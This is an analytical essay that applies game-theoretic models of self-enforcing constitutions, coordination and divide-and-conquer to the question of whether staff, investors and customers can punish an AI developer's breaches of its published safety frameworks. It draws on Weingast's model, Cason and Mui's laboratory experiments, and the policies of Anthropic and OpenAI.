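# Self-enforcing constitutions and whether a firm's stakeholders can punish breaches of AI safety commitments

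## Rules without an outside enforcer: constitutions and AI safety commitments

A self-enforcing constitution is a set of limits that rulers obey because other people would respond to a violation in ways that leave the rulers worse off. Political economists use the idea to explain why some constitutions restrain governments and others have no effect. The idea may also apply to companies. Since 2023, the developers of the most advanced AI systems have published rules on the tests and safeguards they will apply as their models grow more capable. Outsiders can do little to enforce those rules in court, so it matters whether the people a developer depends on (its employees, investors and customers) could enforce them instead.

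People have a reason to obey ordinary contracts because the state can enforce them. If a builder takes a deposit and leaves the roof unfinished, the customer can sue, and if the builder ignores the judgment, officials can seize the builder's property. But a constitution limits the people who command those officials. A court can rule that a president has broken it, but the police and the army, who would have to enforce the ruling, take their orders from the president. Creating another body to guard the constitution doesn't solve the problem, because the guardians also need a reason to do their job.

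Yet some constitutions hold. A well-known explanation by the political scientist Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, is that rulers keep within their limits when they know that enough citizens would act together against a violation. On this view, the hard part is getting citizens to act together. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* applies the economic theory of self-enforcing constitutions to the English charter of 1215, which at first failed to restrain the crown and later succeeded. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, concluded that, slavery aside, constitutional democracy in the United States was self-enforcing by about 1800. But crises over slavery repeatedly threatened the country, and by their account self-enforcing democracy re-emerged only after the Compromise of 1877, and then only for white men. A self-enforcing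 constitution can therefore be stable while excluding many people, if the rulers have no need to fear their resistance.

### Coordination and free riding

The theory uses terms from game theory. A *coordination game* is a situation in which each person's best action depends on what the others do, and more than one stable outcome is possible. For example, when a phone call drops, one person should call back and the other should wait, but it hardly matters who does which. An *equilibrium* is a set of actions in which no one would gain by changing only their own action. Driving on the left in Britain is an equilibrium, and would be even if the whole country would be better off driving on the right.

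When several equilibria are possible, people often settle on a *focal point*, an outcome that each expects the others to see as the obvious one. Friends who lose each other in a railway station, with no working phones, will probably head for the big clock. A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If a manager tells ten employees one at a time that the office will close on Friday, all ten know it, but none can be sure that the other nine do. If the manager announces it to all ten in one room, each can see that the others know too.

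A rule is *self-enforcing* when those bound by it obey because of how others would respond to a breach, without an outside enforcer. For example, two neighbours who share a driveway may each keep it clear for years because either could retaliate by blocking the other in.

Punishing a ruler can look like a different sort of problem, the free-rider problem, in which people benefit from a joint effort whether or not they contribute and so leave the work to others. The difference is easiest to see with numbers. Two tenants have a landlord who has turned off the heating. Heat is worth 5 to each of them, withholding the rent costs whoever does it 1, and the landlord gives in only if both withhold. Now suppose instead that the tenants own the boiler and must pay for its repair. Each can put in 3, and every contribution of 3 improves the heating by an amount worth 2 to each tenant. One tenant's payoffs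 are then:

| What happens | Rent strike | Boiler fund |
|---|---|---|
| Both act | 4 | 1 |
| Only this tenant acts | −1 | −1 |
| Only the other tenant acts | 0 | 2 |
| Neither acts | 0 | 0 |

In the rent strike, each tenant does better by doing what they expect the other to do (4 against 0 if the other strikes, 0 against −1 if the other pays). Both striking and both paying are therefore equilibria, and which one occurs depends on the tenants' expectations. A note reading "I'm in if you are" might be enough to start the strike. It would not get the boiler funded, because there each tenant does better by keeping the money whatever the other does. For that, the tenants need a binding agreement, or enough future dealings with each other that cheating would leave the cheater worse off.

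The strike also shows how confident a punisher must be that others will join. If *p* is the probability that the other tenant strikes, striking brings 4*p* − (1 − *p*), which is 5*p* − 1, and staying out brings 0. A tenant therefore expects to gain by striking if *p* is above 1/5. If the landlord can raise the cost of striking from 1 to 4, the threshold rises to 4/5, even though both tenants would still gain if both struck. In general, the threshold is the cost of acting divided by the gross benefit of success. Retaliation can therefore prevent a punishment that would benefit everyone carrying it out, because each person must be more certain that the others will act.

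Lewisch (1995), writing on punishment and the state, observed that if social order is a coordination problem, a set of rules should stabilise itself once people have found or agreed on it. But the rent strike is a pure coordination problem only because it needs both tenants. In a building of a hundred flats where sixty strikers would be enough, a tenant who is confident that seventy others will strike can keep out of it and still get the heat. Large groups will usually face a mixture of coordination and free-rider problems.

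### What AI developers have promised

A *safety framework* is a document in which an AI developer publishes the tests, safeguards or pauses it will apply as its models grow more capable. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies. The elements they share include a list of capabilities that would pose severe risks, plans for protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft, plans for keeping users from exploiting its dangerous capabilities, and conditions for halting deployment if a model develops those capabilities before the safeguards are ready. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards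 during development, whether or not it plans a release.

Three frameworks matter most as of December 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in effect since July 8. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and the company was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The third is Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists it among the frameworks updated around the Paris AI summit of February 2025.

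The promises vary in firmness, even within one document. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary. The policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. It describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It does promise to delay development and deployment as needed in one scenario, when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Its firmest promises are about procedure. Anthropic promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, to let staff report suspected noncompliance anonymously, to protect them from retaliation, and to commission an outside review roughly once a year. That review checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

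At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to that policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, the trust generally elects and removes the directors who make up the board's majority. The founders' special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, while other employees' special shares carry votes only on certain limited matters. Those limited votes may still matter, since the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Customers and ordinary shareholders have no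 formal part in amending the policy.

OpenAI's arrangements also keep the decisions inside the company. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards, and top leadership can approve or reject the recommendations. A board committee oversees those decisions. It can delay a release until the company has resolved the safety concerns, according to an update for the Paris summit (OpenAI, 2025). Certain senior officers may propose updates to a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The legal department runs that process, and the company publishes material changes within 30 days. Anthropic undertakes to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, and the difference of up to a month could matter to anyone hoping to object in time.

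Because commitments can be amended, a *breach*, which is conduct against a commitment in force, has to be distinguished from a *revision*, which changes the commitment first so that the conduct is no longer against it. Constitutional theory has to deal with the same distinction. Anthropic did both in a trivial case in October 2024, when it disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days later than its three-month interval allowed and released a new version of the policy that extended the interval to six months, as Anthropic (2026) records in its history of the document. That history and the current policy together list nine versions since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Companies can also revise much weightier commitments, including promises to pause, and they have said from the start that they might. The signatories of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul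 Summit 2024* (2024) agreed that their approaches "may evolve" and undertook to give their reasons publicly when that happened.

An outsider therefore has little to take to court. A contract needs an identifiable promise to an identifiable party. A company that publishes a voluntary policy and keeps the right to rewrite it has probably not made such a promise to a worried customer, let alone to the general public. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a policy paper arguing for regulation, describes the frameworks as "self-authored and self-enforced" and says they lack any mechanism for verification or enforcement.

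Legislators have begun to fill part of the gap, since statutes have an outside enforcer. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to meet the baseline requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic likewise handles such requirements in separate compliance documents. But OpenAI keeps its *Preparedness Framework* partly for practices that go beyond what the law requires, and the theory of self-enforcing constitutions might be useful for promises of that sort.

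### From the state to the firm

The version of the theory to be tested replaces the ruler with the company's leadership, the constitution with its safety framework, and the citizens with its *stakeholders*, meaning its employees, investors and customers. The leadership needs their labour, capital and revenue. If the leadership knew that enough stakeholders would withdraw these together after a breach, keeping the commitment would be in its own interest.

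Anthropic's chief executive thinks pressure from these groups is strong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and even if it is accurate, it describes something easier than punishing a breach. The recruit takes a job he or she wanted anyway and doesn't need anyone else to do the same. An employee who resigns in protest gives up a salary and may achieve nothing unless many others resign too.

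Employees don't fit the role of citizens perfectly, because they carry out the leadership's decisions and so in some ways more closely resemble a state's officials. This difference may help the theory. *The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions* offers a rival to the citizen-based theory, arguing that rulers are constrained by their dependence on administrators to implement policy. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, worked out two ways this could happen. Administrators may fear that taking part in a violation will harm them after the current ruler loses power. And each administrator's willingness to carry out an illegal order depends on what they expect the others to do. An engineer whose manager wants to skip a required safety test could reason in either of these ways. Such a refusal might need far fewer people than a mass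 resignation, provided the company can't easily replace them.

A more serious problem for the analogy is who would be hurt. Citizens who resist a ruler are mostly defending their own rights, whereas the worst outcomes that safety frameworks address, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, would fall largely on people who neither work for the developer nor buy from it. Stakeholders would have to make sacrifices mainly for others, and many of them profit from the faster release that a breach might allow. A company, unlike a sovereign, is also subject to outside courts and could sign an enforceable contract if it wanted to be bound. Its choice of a voluntary framework is therefore some evidence of how far its leadership wants to be constrained.

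Stakeholders can enforce a firm's AI safety commitments as a court would only if five conditions all hold. Any one of them can fail while the others hold, so each needs examining separately.

1. **Stakeholders see the breach.** Much of the evidence sits inside the company. The research institute GovAI welcomed the risk reports that Anthropic introduced in 2026 but noted, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that they still rely largely on self-reporting.
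2. **They recognise it as a breach.** In March 2025 METR (2025) found no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk, so two well-informed people can look at the same release and disagree about whether it broke a promise.
3. **Enough of them want to punish it.** Some may think the breach justified, and others may stand to gain from it.
4. **Each expects the others to act.** Private anger is not enough here. In the rent strike, two furious tenants will both pay up if each thinks the other will.
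5. **Their joint action would hurt.** The leadership must be unable to replace them quickly, and must know this before it decides.

Good conduct by a developer is weak evidence that these conditions hold. On November 30, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The leadership may have feared how its staff or customers would react, but it may equally have believed that a pause was right or wanted to influence legislation. If the theory is correct, a credible threat of punishment prevents breaches without ever being carried out, so a company deterred by such a threat looks the same from outside as one whose leaders never wanted to break their word. Cases in which leaders did something that many stakeholders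 opposed, and the stakeholders had to decide whether to act, are more informative.

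## Weingast's model: punishing a ruler as a coordination problem

Weingast's model has three players: a sovereign, who controls the government, and two groups of citizens, A and B. The sovereign moves first. He can respect both groups' rights or commit a *transgression*, which takes something from them in violation of a limit. Each group then chooses, without knowing the other's choice, whether to *challenge* him or *acquiesce*. Challenging him harms the group that does it, and it succeeds only if both groups join. A group that challenges alone loses what the sovereign took and is also harmed by resisting. *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast 2005) uses the same three players to explain why officials might keep to the limits stated in a constitution.

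The economists Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, gave the game numbers so that people could play it for money in a laboratory. If the leader respects both groups and neither resists, he gets 6 and each group gets 8. If he transgresses against both, the payoffs depend on what they do next:

| After a transgression against both | Leader | Group A | Group B |
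|---|---|---|---|
| Both acquiesce | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Only A challenges | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Only B challenges | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Both challenge | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Each group loses 6 from a transgression, but the leader gains only 3 from each because half of what he seizes is wasted. A group that challenges him loses 1 whether or not the challenge succeeds. The three players' payoffs add up to 22 when the leader behaves, 16 when he gets away with a transgression and 14 when the groups defeat him. The groups much prefer winning to submitting, but society as a whole does best when the threat of resistance deters the leader and nobody has to carry it out.

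### Two stable outcomes

Suppose the leader has already transgressed. If A expects B to acquiesce, A gets 1 by challenging and 2 by acquiescing, so it acquiesces. If A expects B to challenge, it gets 7 by challenging and 2 by acquiescing, so it challenges. B is in the same position. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both groups acquiesce and one where both challenge, and both groups do far better in the second. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

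If the leader expects the groups to acquiesce, he transgresses, because that gets him 12 rather than 6. If he expects a joint challenge, he holds back, because transgressing would get him 0 rather than 6. The same people with the same payoffs can therefore end up with a lawless or a lawful ruler, depending on what everyone expects.

This result holds only if the leader must treat both groups alike. If he can take from one group and share the proceeds with the other, the leader's restraint is no longer an equilibrium when the players meet only once. Weingast relied on repeated play to restore it.

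### How sure each side has to be

Challenging can be group A's better choice even when A thinks B probably won't challenge. If A puts the probability that B will challenge at *p*, challenging brings A an expected payoff of 7*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 6*p* + 1, while acquiescing brings 2 whatever B does. Challenging is therefore better when *p* is above 1/6. The rent strike's rule gives the same threshold, with a cost of 1 and a gross benefit of 6.

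The leader's choice depends on the chance, *q*, that he thinks both groups will challenge him. A transgression brings him 12(1 − *q*) on average and restraint brings 6, so he does better to hold back when *q* is above 1/2. Both thresholds follow by arithmetic from Cason and Mui's published payoffs. They are not estimates of how confident real citizens or rulers need to be, and other payoffs would give other thresholds.

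The leader is hard to deter because he must expect both groups to challenge him. If he thinks each will challenge with probability *r*, independently of the other, the chance of a joint challenge is *r*², and he holds back only if *r* is above about 0.71. Two groups might each be willing to resist at a one-in-five chance of success while the leader, who can't see this, thinks they will submit. He will then transgress and they will defeat him, which leaves the three with the lowest combined payoff in the game. Groups that want to prevent a transgression therefore have to show the leader beforehand that they are ready to resist. In the first ten rounds of Cason and Mui's sessions, transgressions against both groups met joint resistance 69% of the time, and nearly all later transgressions took from one group and bought off the other.

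### What a written limit changes

A constitution can change *p*, but it doesn't change these payoffs. A group that resists loses the same 1 and recovers the same 6 whether or not the leader's act violates a constitution.

Suppose a ruler starts collecting a tax that parliament never approved. Group A is outraged but sees only a one-in-ten chance that group B agrees and will act. Challenging the ruler is then worth 1.6 to A, less than the 2 it gets by submitting. Suppose instead that the two groups had earlier published a joint list of things no ruler may do, including collecting unapproved taxes. If the list raises A's estimate to one half, challenging is worth 4. B can reason in the same way, and each group knows that the other has the list. The list gives them a focal point for resistance without reducing what either group loses by resisting.

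Mittal and Weingast, in *Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court*, call the need for such focal points the *consensus condition*. Citizens usually disagree about rights and about how government should work, so they are unlikely to resist at the same moment unless something guides them. They must also think that the outcome is worth defending. Mittal and Weingast say that "we know too little" about where focal points come from, though pacts between rival elites in a crisis have often produced them. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, address the further problem of who decides whether a particular act is on the list, as part of a wider account of punishment without a central authority.

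Weingast applied the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688–89. The political elite was split between Whigs and Tories, who disagreed about how much obedience subjects owed a king. Charles II had moved against the Whigs in the early 1680s with Tory support. His brother James II then alienated the Tories too, by suspending laws on his own authority and giving Catholics offices the law barred them from holding. In June 1688 leading men from both parties invited William of Orange, James's Dutch son-in-law, to bring an army. James's support collapsed, and he fled to France in December.

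In February 1689 a clerk read the Declaration of Rights to William and his wife Mary, just before the Lords and Commons offered them the crown. It listed what James had done and declared it illegal. Among other things, it said that a king could not suspend laws, raise money or keep a peacetime army without Parliament's consent. Whigs and Tories now had a short public list of acts that both had condemned, and they remembered having acted together against a king who committed them, though the text made rebelling against William no less dangerous for a Tory landowner. PolicyEd (2022), a teaching site run by the Hoover Institution, concludes that later monarchs could keep the throne only by protecting the people's rights.

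It is hard to say how much of the later restraint came from the Declaration, because payoffs had changed along with expectations. After 1689 Parliament also tightly controlled the crown's revenue, which William needed for his war with France, so a king who broke the rules could now expect to run short of money.

James Madison, the chief designer of the US Constitution, feared that written rights would be mere "parchment barriers" with little effect by themselves. *Parchment and Politics* (Levinson, 2011) recalls his argument that if a rebellion alarmed the people as well as the government, no written prohibition would stop them from suspending habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention. In the model's terms, people who want the transgression won't challenge it at any value of *p*.

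### Lowering the stakes, and the American case

Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, report an estimated half-life of sixteen years for democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005. According to Mittal and Weingast, a constitution needs coordination against transgressions to survive, but it must also meet a *limit condition* and a condition they call *adaptive efficiency*.

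The limit condition requires a constitution to lower the stakes of politics. People who fear that a government will ruin them may support a coup even if they think ruin is unlikely. Suppose a landowner would lose 5 from a coup and 50 from a hostile government. He expects to gain from the coup if he thinks the chance of a hostile government is above 1/10. If the constitution credibly caps his loss under a hostile government at 10, that chance has to be above 1/2. Mittal and Weingast cite Spain in 1936 and Chile in 1973 as cases in which high stakes led to coups. To meet the condition, the limits must protect whatever matters most to those with the power to disrupt democracy, but they need not protect anyone else.

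Adaptive efficiency is the capacity to adjust to shocks within the constitutional framework. The first American constitution, the Articles of Confederation, had very little of it, because every state legislature had to approve any amendment. *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* (Mittal, Rakove and Weingast, 2010) describes how Rhode Island effectively blocked a proposed 5% import duty that would have helped Congress borrow abroad.

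The constitution that replaced the Articles also came close to failing. Weingast writes, in a passage quoted on the economics site Econlib, that Madison and Jefferson thought it had failed by the late 1790s. It survived partly because enough supporters of the governing Federalists agreed that their party was using its powers illegitimately and switched sides to vote President John Adams out in 1800. This is the kind of challenge the model requires, and it was a very small burden on each voter.

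Slavery was the exception to the stability that followed. Weingast's unpublished book manuscript *Institutions and Political Commitment* (2002) argues that slaveholders stayed in the union because of an informal rule that kept free and slave states equal in number. There were eight of each by 1796, and Congress then admitted states in pairs until 1850, so that North and South could each block legislation in the Senate. The rule became harder to maintain as immigration increased the North's population and rising slave prices made slavery uneconomic in the West. Lincoln promised to leave slavery alone where it existed, but he couldn't bind the next president, and eleven of the fifteen slave states seceded. Until then, the limit condition had been met by protecting slaveholders' property in enslaved people, who had no power to disrupt the bargain.

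A promise can give very little protection to people who cannot punish a breach. King John confirmed a charter of rights for England's small Jewish community in 1201, and Edward I broke it by expelling them in 1290. According to *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta*, the charter failed because it did not serve the other groups whose help a rebellion would have needed. The outsiders whom AI safety frameworks are meant to protect are in a similar position.

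### The same game inside an AI developer

To apply the game to a company, let the sovereign be a developer's leadership and the two groups be the researchers who train its models and the engineers who keep them running for customers. The company has promised to complete certain safety tests before each release. A rival launches a better model, and the leadership considers skipping the tests. Each group can threaten to leave or carry on working. Some of the model's assumptions fit this situation better than others:

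| In the model | At the developer | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| The leader gains from an unopposed transgression (12 against 6) | An earlier release brings revenue and attention | Plausible, but the size of the gain is a guess |
| A joint challenge leaves the leader worse off than restraint (0 against 6) | Losing both groups would cripple the company | Plausible if replacements are scarce; the 0 is a guess |
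| A lone challenger loses (1 against 2) | One group's protest fails and costs it pay or influence | Plausible, unless that group is indispensable |
| A transgression costs each group 6 | Skipping the tests harms the staff | A guess, and some staff might gain |

The harm to the staff matters most. Suppose a group still gets 8 when the leadership keeps its word and gets *x* after an unopposed breach, and that challenging lowers its payoff by *c*. A challenge then brings 8 − *c* if the other group joins and *x* − *c* if it doesn't, while acquiescing brings *x*. Challenging is better when *p*, the probability that the other group joins, is above *c*/(8 − *x*). With Cason and Mui's numbers, *x* is 2 and *c* is 1, so the threshold is again 1/6. If *c* stays at 1 but the staff feel that skipping the tests lowers their payoff by only 2, *x* is 6 and the threshold rises to 1/2. Once *x* reaches 7,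 a group has no reason to challenge even if it is certain that the other will join.

Employees who own shares in the company could easily be in that last position. They would then resist only if they cared enough about something else, such as their own reputations or the people an unsafe model might hurt. Weingast's model takes such motives as given, so it can't be used to estimate how strong they are.

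The leadership's threshold also depends on how much a walkout would hurt it. If it could hire replacements quickly, so that a joint walkout left it with 4 instead of 0, it would hold back only if it thought the chance of a walkout was above 3/4. If a walkout left it with 6 or more, no threat from the staff would deter it.

The model also treats each group as a single player, but a real staff group might have hundreds of members, each of whom has to guess what the rest will do. This makes punishment harder to coordinate, but employees can leave much more easily than citizens can. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* points out that traders keep their promises partly because a cheated partner can stop dealing with them, whereas most subjects can't stop dealing with their king. An engineer can move to a rival without waiting for anyone else. One departure seldom hurts a large company, but a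 steady loss of staff might, even if nobody organised it.

A safety framework could serve as the focal point for the two groups, as the Declaration of Rights did for Whigs and Tories. But the leadership can revise the framework before a disputed release. Douglass North and Weingast make the general point, in an article featured in PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?*, that rules a sovereign can readily revise work very differently from the same rules when he can't revise them. If staff expect the framework to change whenever it becomes inconvenient, they can infer little from it about when their colleagues will act.

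A leader might still have reasons to make punishment easier. Myerson (2019) modelled leaders who compete for power and are tempted, after winning, to withhold the rewards they promised their supporters. A leader who organises his supporters into a court that could bring him down can recruit more of them, because they have reason to believe his promises. A developer that wants to hire people who care about safety might benefit in the same way from giving them real power over its leadership.

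### Whether the model can be wrong

A model with several equilibria can seem to explain anything. If a constitution holds, the theorist can say that citizens had coordinated on defending it, and if it collapses, that they hadn't. Both explanations fit the same payoffs, and the theorist can give either one without anyone having measured what the citizens expected. Levinson makes a related complaint that calling constitutions self-enforcing "just pushes the puzzle back" to why powerful people don't override them.

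This objection is partly right, since no one can predict from the payoffs alone which equilibrium a country or a company will reach. But the payoffs do rule out some behavior. In the model, a leader who is sure that the groups will acquiesce does not restrain himself, and staff whose *x* is above 7 never mount a joint challenge, whatever they expect of each other. A mass protest by such staff would count against the model. A defender could reply that the staff must have cared more about safety than anyone thought, so a fair test would have to measure their motives beforehand.

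Researchers can also specify the conditions for self-enforcement and then check which constitutions met them. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* estimates that more than half of constitutions will not last twenty years, so there are many failures to examine. Magna Carta allows a comparison within one country. King John disregarded the 1215 charter within 90 days, while the reissued version, completed in 1225, did constrain the crown. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* checks whether each charter's limits were clear and public, whether it benefited both the ruler and the citizens who made the bargain, and whether it offered something to every group whose help a rebellion would need. It finds that the reissued charter met all these conditions and the original did not. This is some evidence for the theory, but knowing which charter lasted could bias how researchers score the two.

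The best reply is that the theory depends on there being more than one equilibrium. If payoffs alone determined what people did, a written limit could matter only by changing those payoffs. The theory predicts that public or shared information can change what people do while their payoffs stay the same, and an experimenter can test that. When Cason and Mui let the two groups exchange non-binding messages, leaders transgressed less often. Outside the laboratory, the nearest equivalent is evidence from before the outcome of what people expected. In a company, that could include who had signed a protest, whether the signatories knew how many others had signed, and what the leadership believed the signatories would do next.

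## Buying off some of the punishers: divide and conquer in theory and in the laboratory

A leader who fears joint resistance can take from only one group and give the other a share of the proceeds. Political scientists call this *divide and conquer*. Suppose the leadership of an AI developer promises its safety researchers computing power, then takes half of it to train the next product. The product engineers get their model sooner as a result. If the leadership will give way only when both teams object, the researchers need the support of engineers who benefit from the breach.

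In Cason and Mui's version of Weingast's game, a leader who takes from group A alone keeps 2 of the 3 units he gains and gives 1 to group B. The payoffs are then:

| After a transgression against A | Leader | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both acquiesce | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Only A challenges | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Only B challenges | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Both challenge | 0 | 7 | 7 |

B gets 9 by acquiescing, whatever A does. It gets 7 by challenging if A joins in and 8 if A doesn't, so in a single round a group B that cares only about its own payoff never challenges. A can work out that its own challenge would fail and leave it with 1 instead of 2, so A acquiesces too. The leader ends up with 8, compared with the 6 he would get by respecting both groups. He would get 12 by taking from both, but if he expects them to resist that together, dividing them is his best option. B could promise to help A,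 but A has no reason to believe it, because B would do better by breaking the promise.

In a single round, the leader doesn't need the bribe to keep B from joining a challenge. If he kept all 3 units for himself, B would still have its usual 8. A successful joint challenge would leave B with 7, because it would lose 1 unit by fighting for someone else.

### Repeated play as a remedy

Weingast answered that rulers and citizens deal with each other many times, so B might fight for A today to get A's help later. He assumed that the players use *trigger strategies*, meaning they behave one way until somebody departs from the pattern and then switch permanently. Each group challenges every transgression, including those that benefit it, as long as the other group has always done the same. If either group ever lets a transgression pass, both stop resisting and the leader exploits them from then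 on.

Whether B goes along with this depends on how much it cares about the future. The *discount factor*, *d*, is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round, and it lies between 0 and 1. A payoff of 1 in every round from the next one onwards is worth *d* + *d*² + *d*³ and so on, which adds up to *d*/(1 − *d*). B's choice can then be worked out from the published payoffs:

- If B challenges alongside A, it gets 7 now and 8 in every later round, worth 7 + 8*d*/(1 − *d*).
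- If B acquiesces, it gets 9 now and 2 in every later round, worth 9 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*).

By challenging, B gives up 2 now to protect 6 in every later round. This is worthwhile when 6*d*/(1 − *d*) is at least 2, or *d* is at least 1/4, which is the threshold Cason and Mui give. It is not very demanding, since B need only value a payoff in the next round at a quarter of the same payoff now.

But B will challenge the transgression only if it believes that it will become a victim by letting it pass. If B expects to remain the favoured party forever, acquiescing brings it 9 in every round, while challenging brings 7 now and at most 8 in each later round of restraint, so challenging is not worthwhile at any discount factor. Permanent exploitation of A can therefore also be an equilibrium, with B acquiescing because it gains and A acquiescing because it would be fighting alone.

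Most people in B's position would be unsure which future to expect. Suppose B thinks that if it acquiesces now, it will be exploited in every later round with probability *s* and will otherwise stay the favoured party. With the same payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, B does better to challenge if *s* is above about 0.17. With a discount factor of 0.5, *s* has to be above about 0.43. An engineer who plans to leave the company next year cares less about how it will treat its staff later, so that engineer would have to think being next was more likely before resisting.

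### How bystanders judge whether they are next

Che, Huang and Lim (2026), in *First They Came for the Others*, built a theory of divide and conquer around this uncertainty. Only the attacker knows how much he would gain from attacking each of two victims, but everyone knows that the first is his more natural target. After he attacks, the first victim decides whether to fight. The bystander sees that decision before making her own, so the two can't end up not resisting simply because each was waiting for the other. If the bystander knew that she was next, she would join, and the first victim would fight, expecting her help. Division works only because the bystander may reasonably think that the attacker wants to attack only the first victim.

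The bystander weighs the chance that she is next against what she would lose by joining the resistance. If she would lose, on average, 60% as much from joint resistance as from being conquered, she stays out unless she thinks that chance is above 60%.

Raising the cost of an attack discourages some attackers, but it also makes any remaining attack look more like an exception, because the attacker must have had a special reason for it. In a numerical example by Che and colleagues, no attacks occur when the cost is just under a quarter of the most an attacker could gain from one victim. When the cost reaches a quarter, the bystander can plausibly see an attack as a private quarrel. If the victims then respond in the way that suits the attacker best, the probability of an attack jumps from zero to about 94%.

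A developer with a good safety record might therefore get away with its first breach more easily than one its staff already distrust, because its staff would assume that something unusual had forced the decision. Che and colleagues recall the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who described removing his opponents slice by slice as "salami tactics". Each group that remained could hope that it wasn't next. A leadership that cut back its safety tests one release at a time, with a separate excuse for each, would put its employees in a similar position. In the theory, an attacker benefits from presenting the first attack as a special case, and early victims benefit from linking it to a wider campaign. These predictions come from a mathematical model rather than data on real bystanders, but they suggest that staff would argue after a breach about whether it was a one-off.

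### Leaders who retaliate, and bystanders who resist anyway

Trigger strategies in repeated play give the groups a reason to help each other, but Cason and Mui noticed that the leader can also respond to past behaviour by punishing whichever group helped. If B challenges a transgression that benefits B, the leader can take from B in the next round and share the proceeds with A. B then has to rely on A to refuse the bribe.

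Some people might resist anyway because they dislike what the leader is doing. Economists say that people who care about more than their own payoff have *social preferences*. Suppose B values the leader's defeat at *v*, on top of its payoff of 7. In a single round, if *p* is the probability that A challenges, challenging is worth *p*(7 + *v*) + 8(1 − *p*) to B, and acquiescing is worth 9. B does better to challenge when *p* is above 1/(*v* − 1). This threshold is 1/2 if *v* is 3, and 1/5 if *v* is 6. If *v* is 2 or less, B never gains by challenging.

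A strong enough moral motive therefore turns the situation back into a coordination game, in which B will resist if it is confident enough that A will too. Cason and Mui reach the same conclusion with a slightly different motive, which makes some responders worse off the more a transgressing leader earns. They add that nobody can see who has such preferences, so a victim has to guess whether the person profiting from the transgression would help to stop it.

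### What happened when students played the game

Cason and Mui tested these ideas in a series of experiments. In the basic design, students played for money in groups of three, with one leader and two responders. The instructions used neutral language, so "Person 1" chose one of four "earnings squares", and the other two then chose X or Y without knowing that these meant acquiescing and challenging.

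Cason and Mui (2007), in *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, studied what happens when leaders and responders meet only once. Without messages, leaders refrained from any transgression 7% of the time. When responders could send each other non-binding messages about whether they intended to resist, this rose to between 25% and 37%, depending on whether the messages came before or after the leader's choice. If everyone had cared only about money, the messages should have made no difference. In sessions where the leader could read the messages, responders sent different ones, and leaders used them to decide whom to target.

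Their later study of repeated play, whose payoffs appear above, added 378 students at Monash University in Australia and Purdue University in the United States. Some groups stayed together for 50 rounds and others for eight. In a third arrangement, the experimenter threw an eight-sided die after each round, and the group continued unless it came up 8. In half of the arrangements, each responder could privately tell the other "X" or "Y" after seeing the leader's decision. Cason and Mui compared the results with those of 144 students from the 2007 study, whose groups changed every round. After the first 20 rounds, the rates were as follows, with joint resistance measured as a share of divide-and-conquer transgressions:

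| How long groups stayed together | Leader transgressed, no messages | Leader transgressed, with messages | Joint resistance, no messages | Joint resistance, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Eight rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Until the die came up 8 | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

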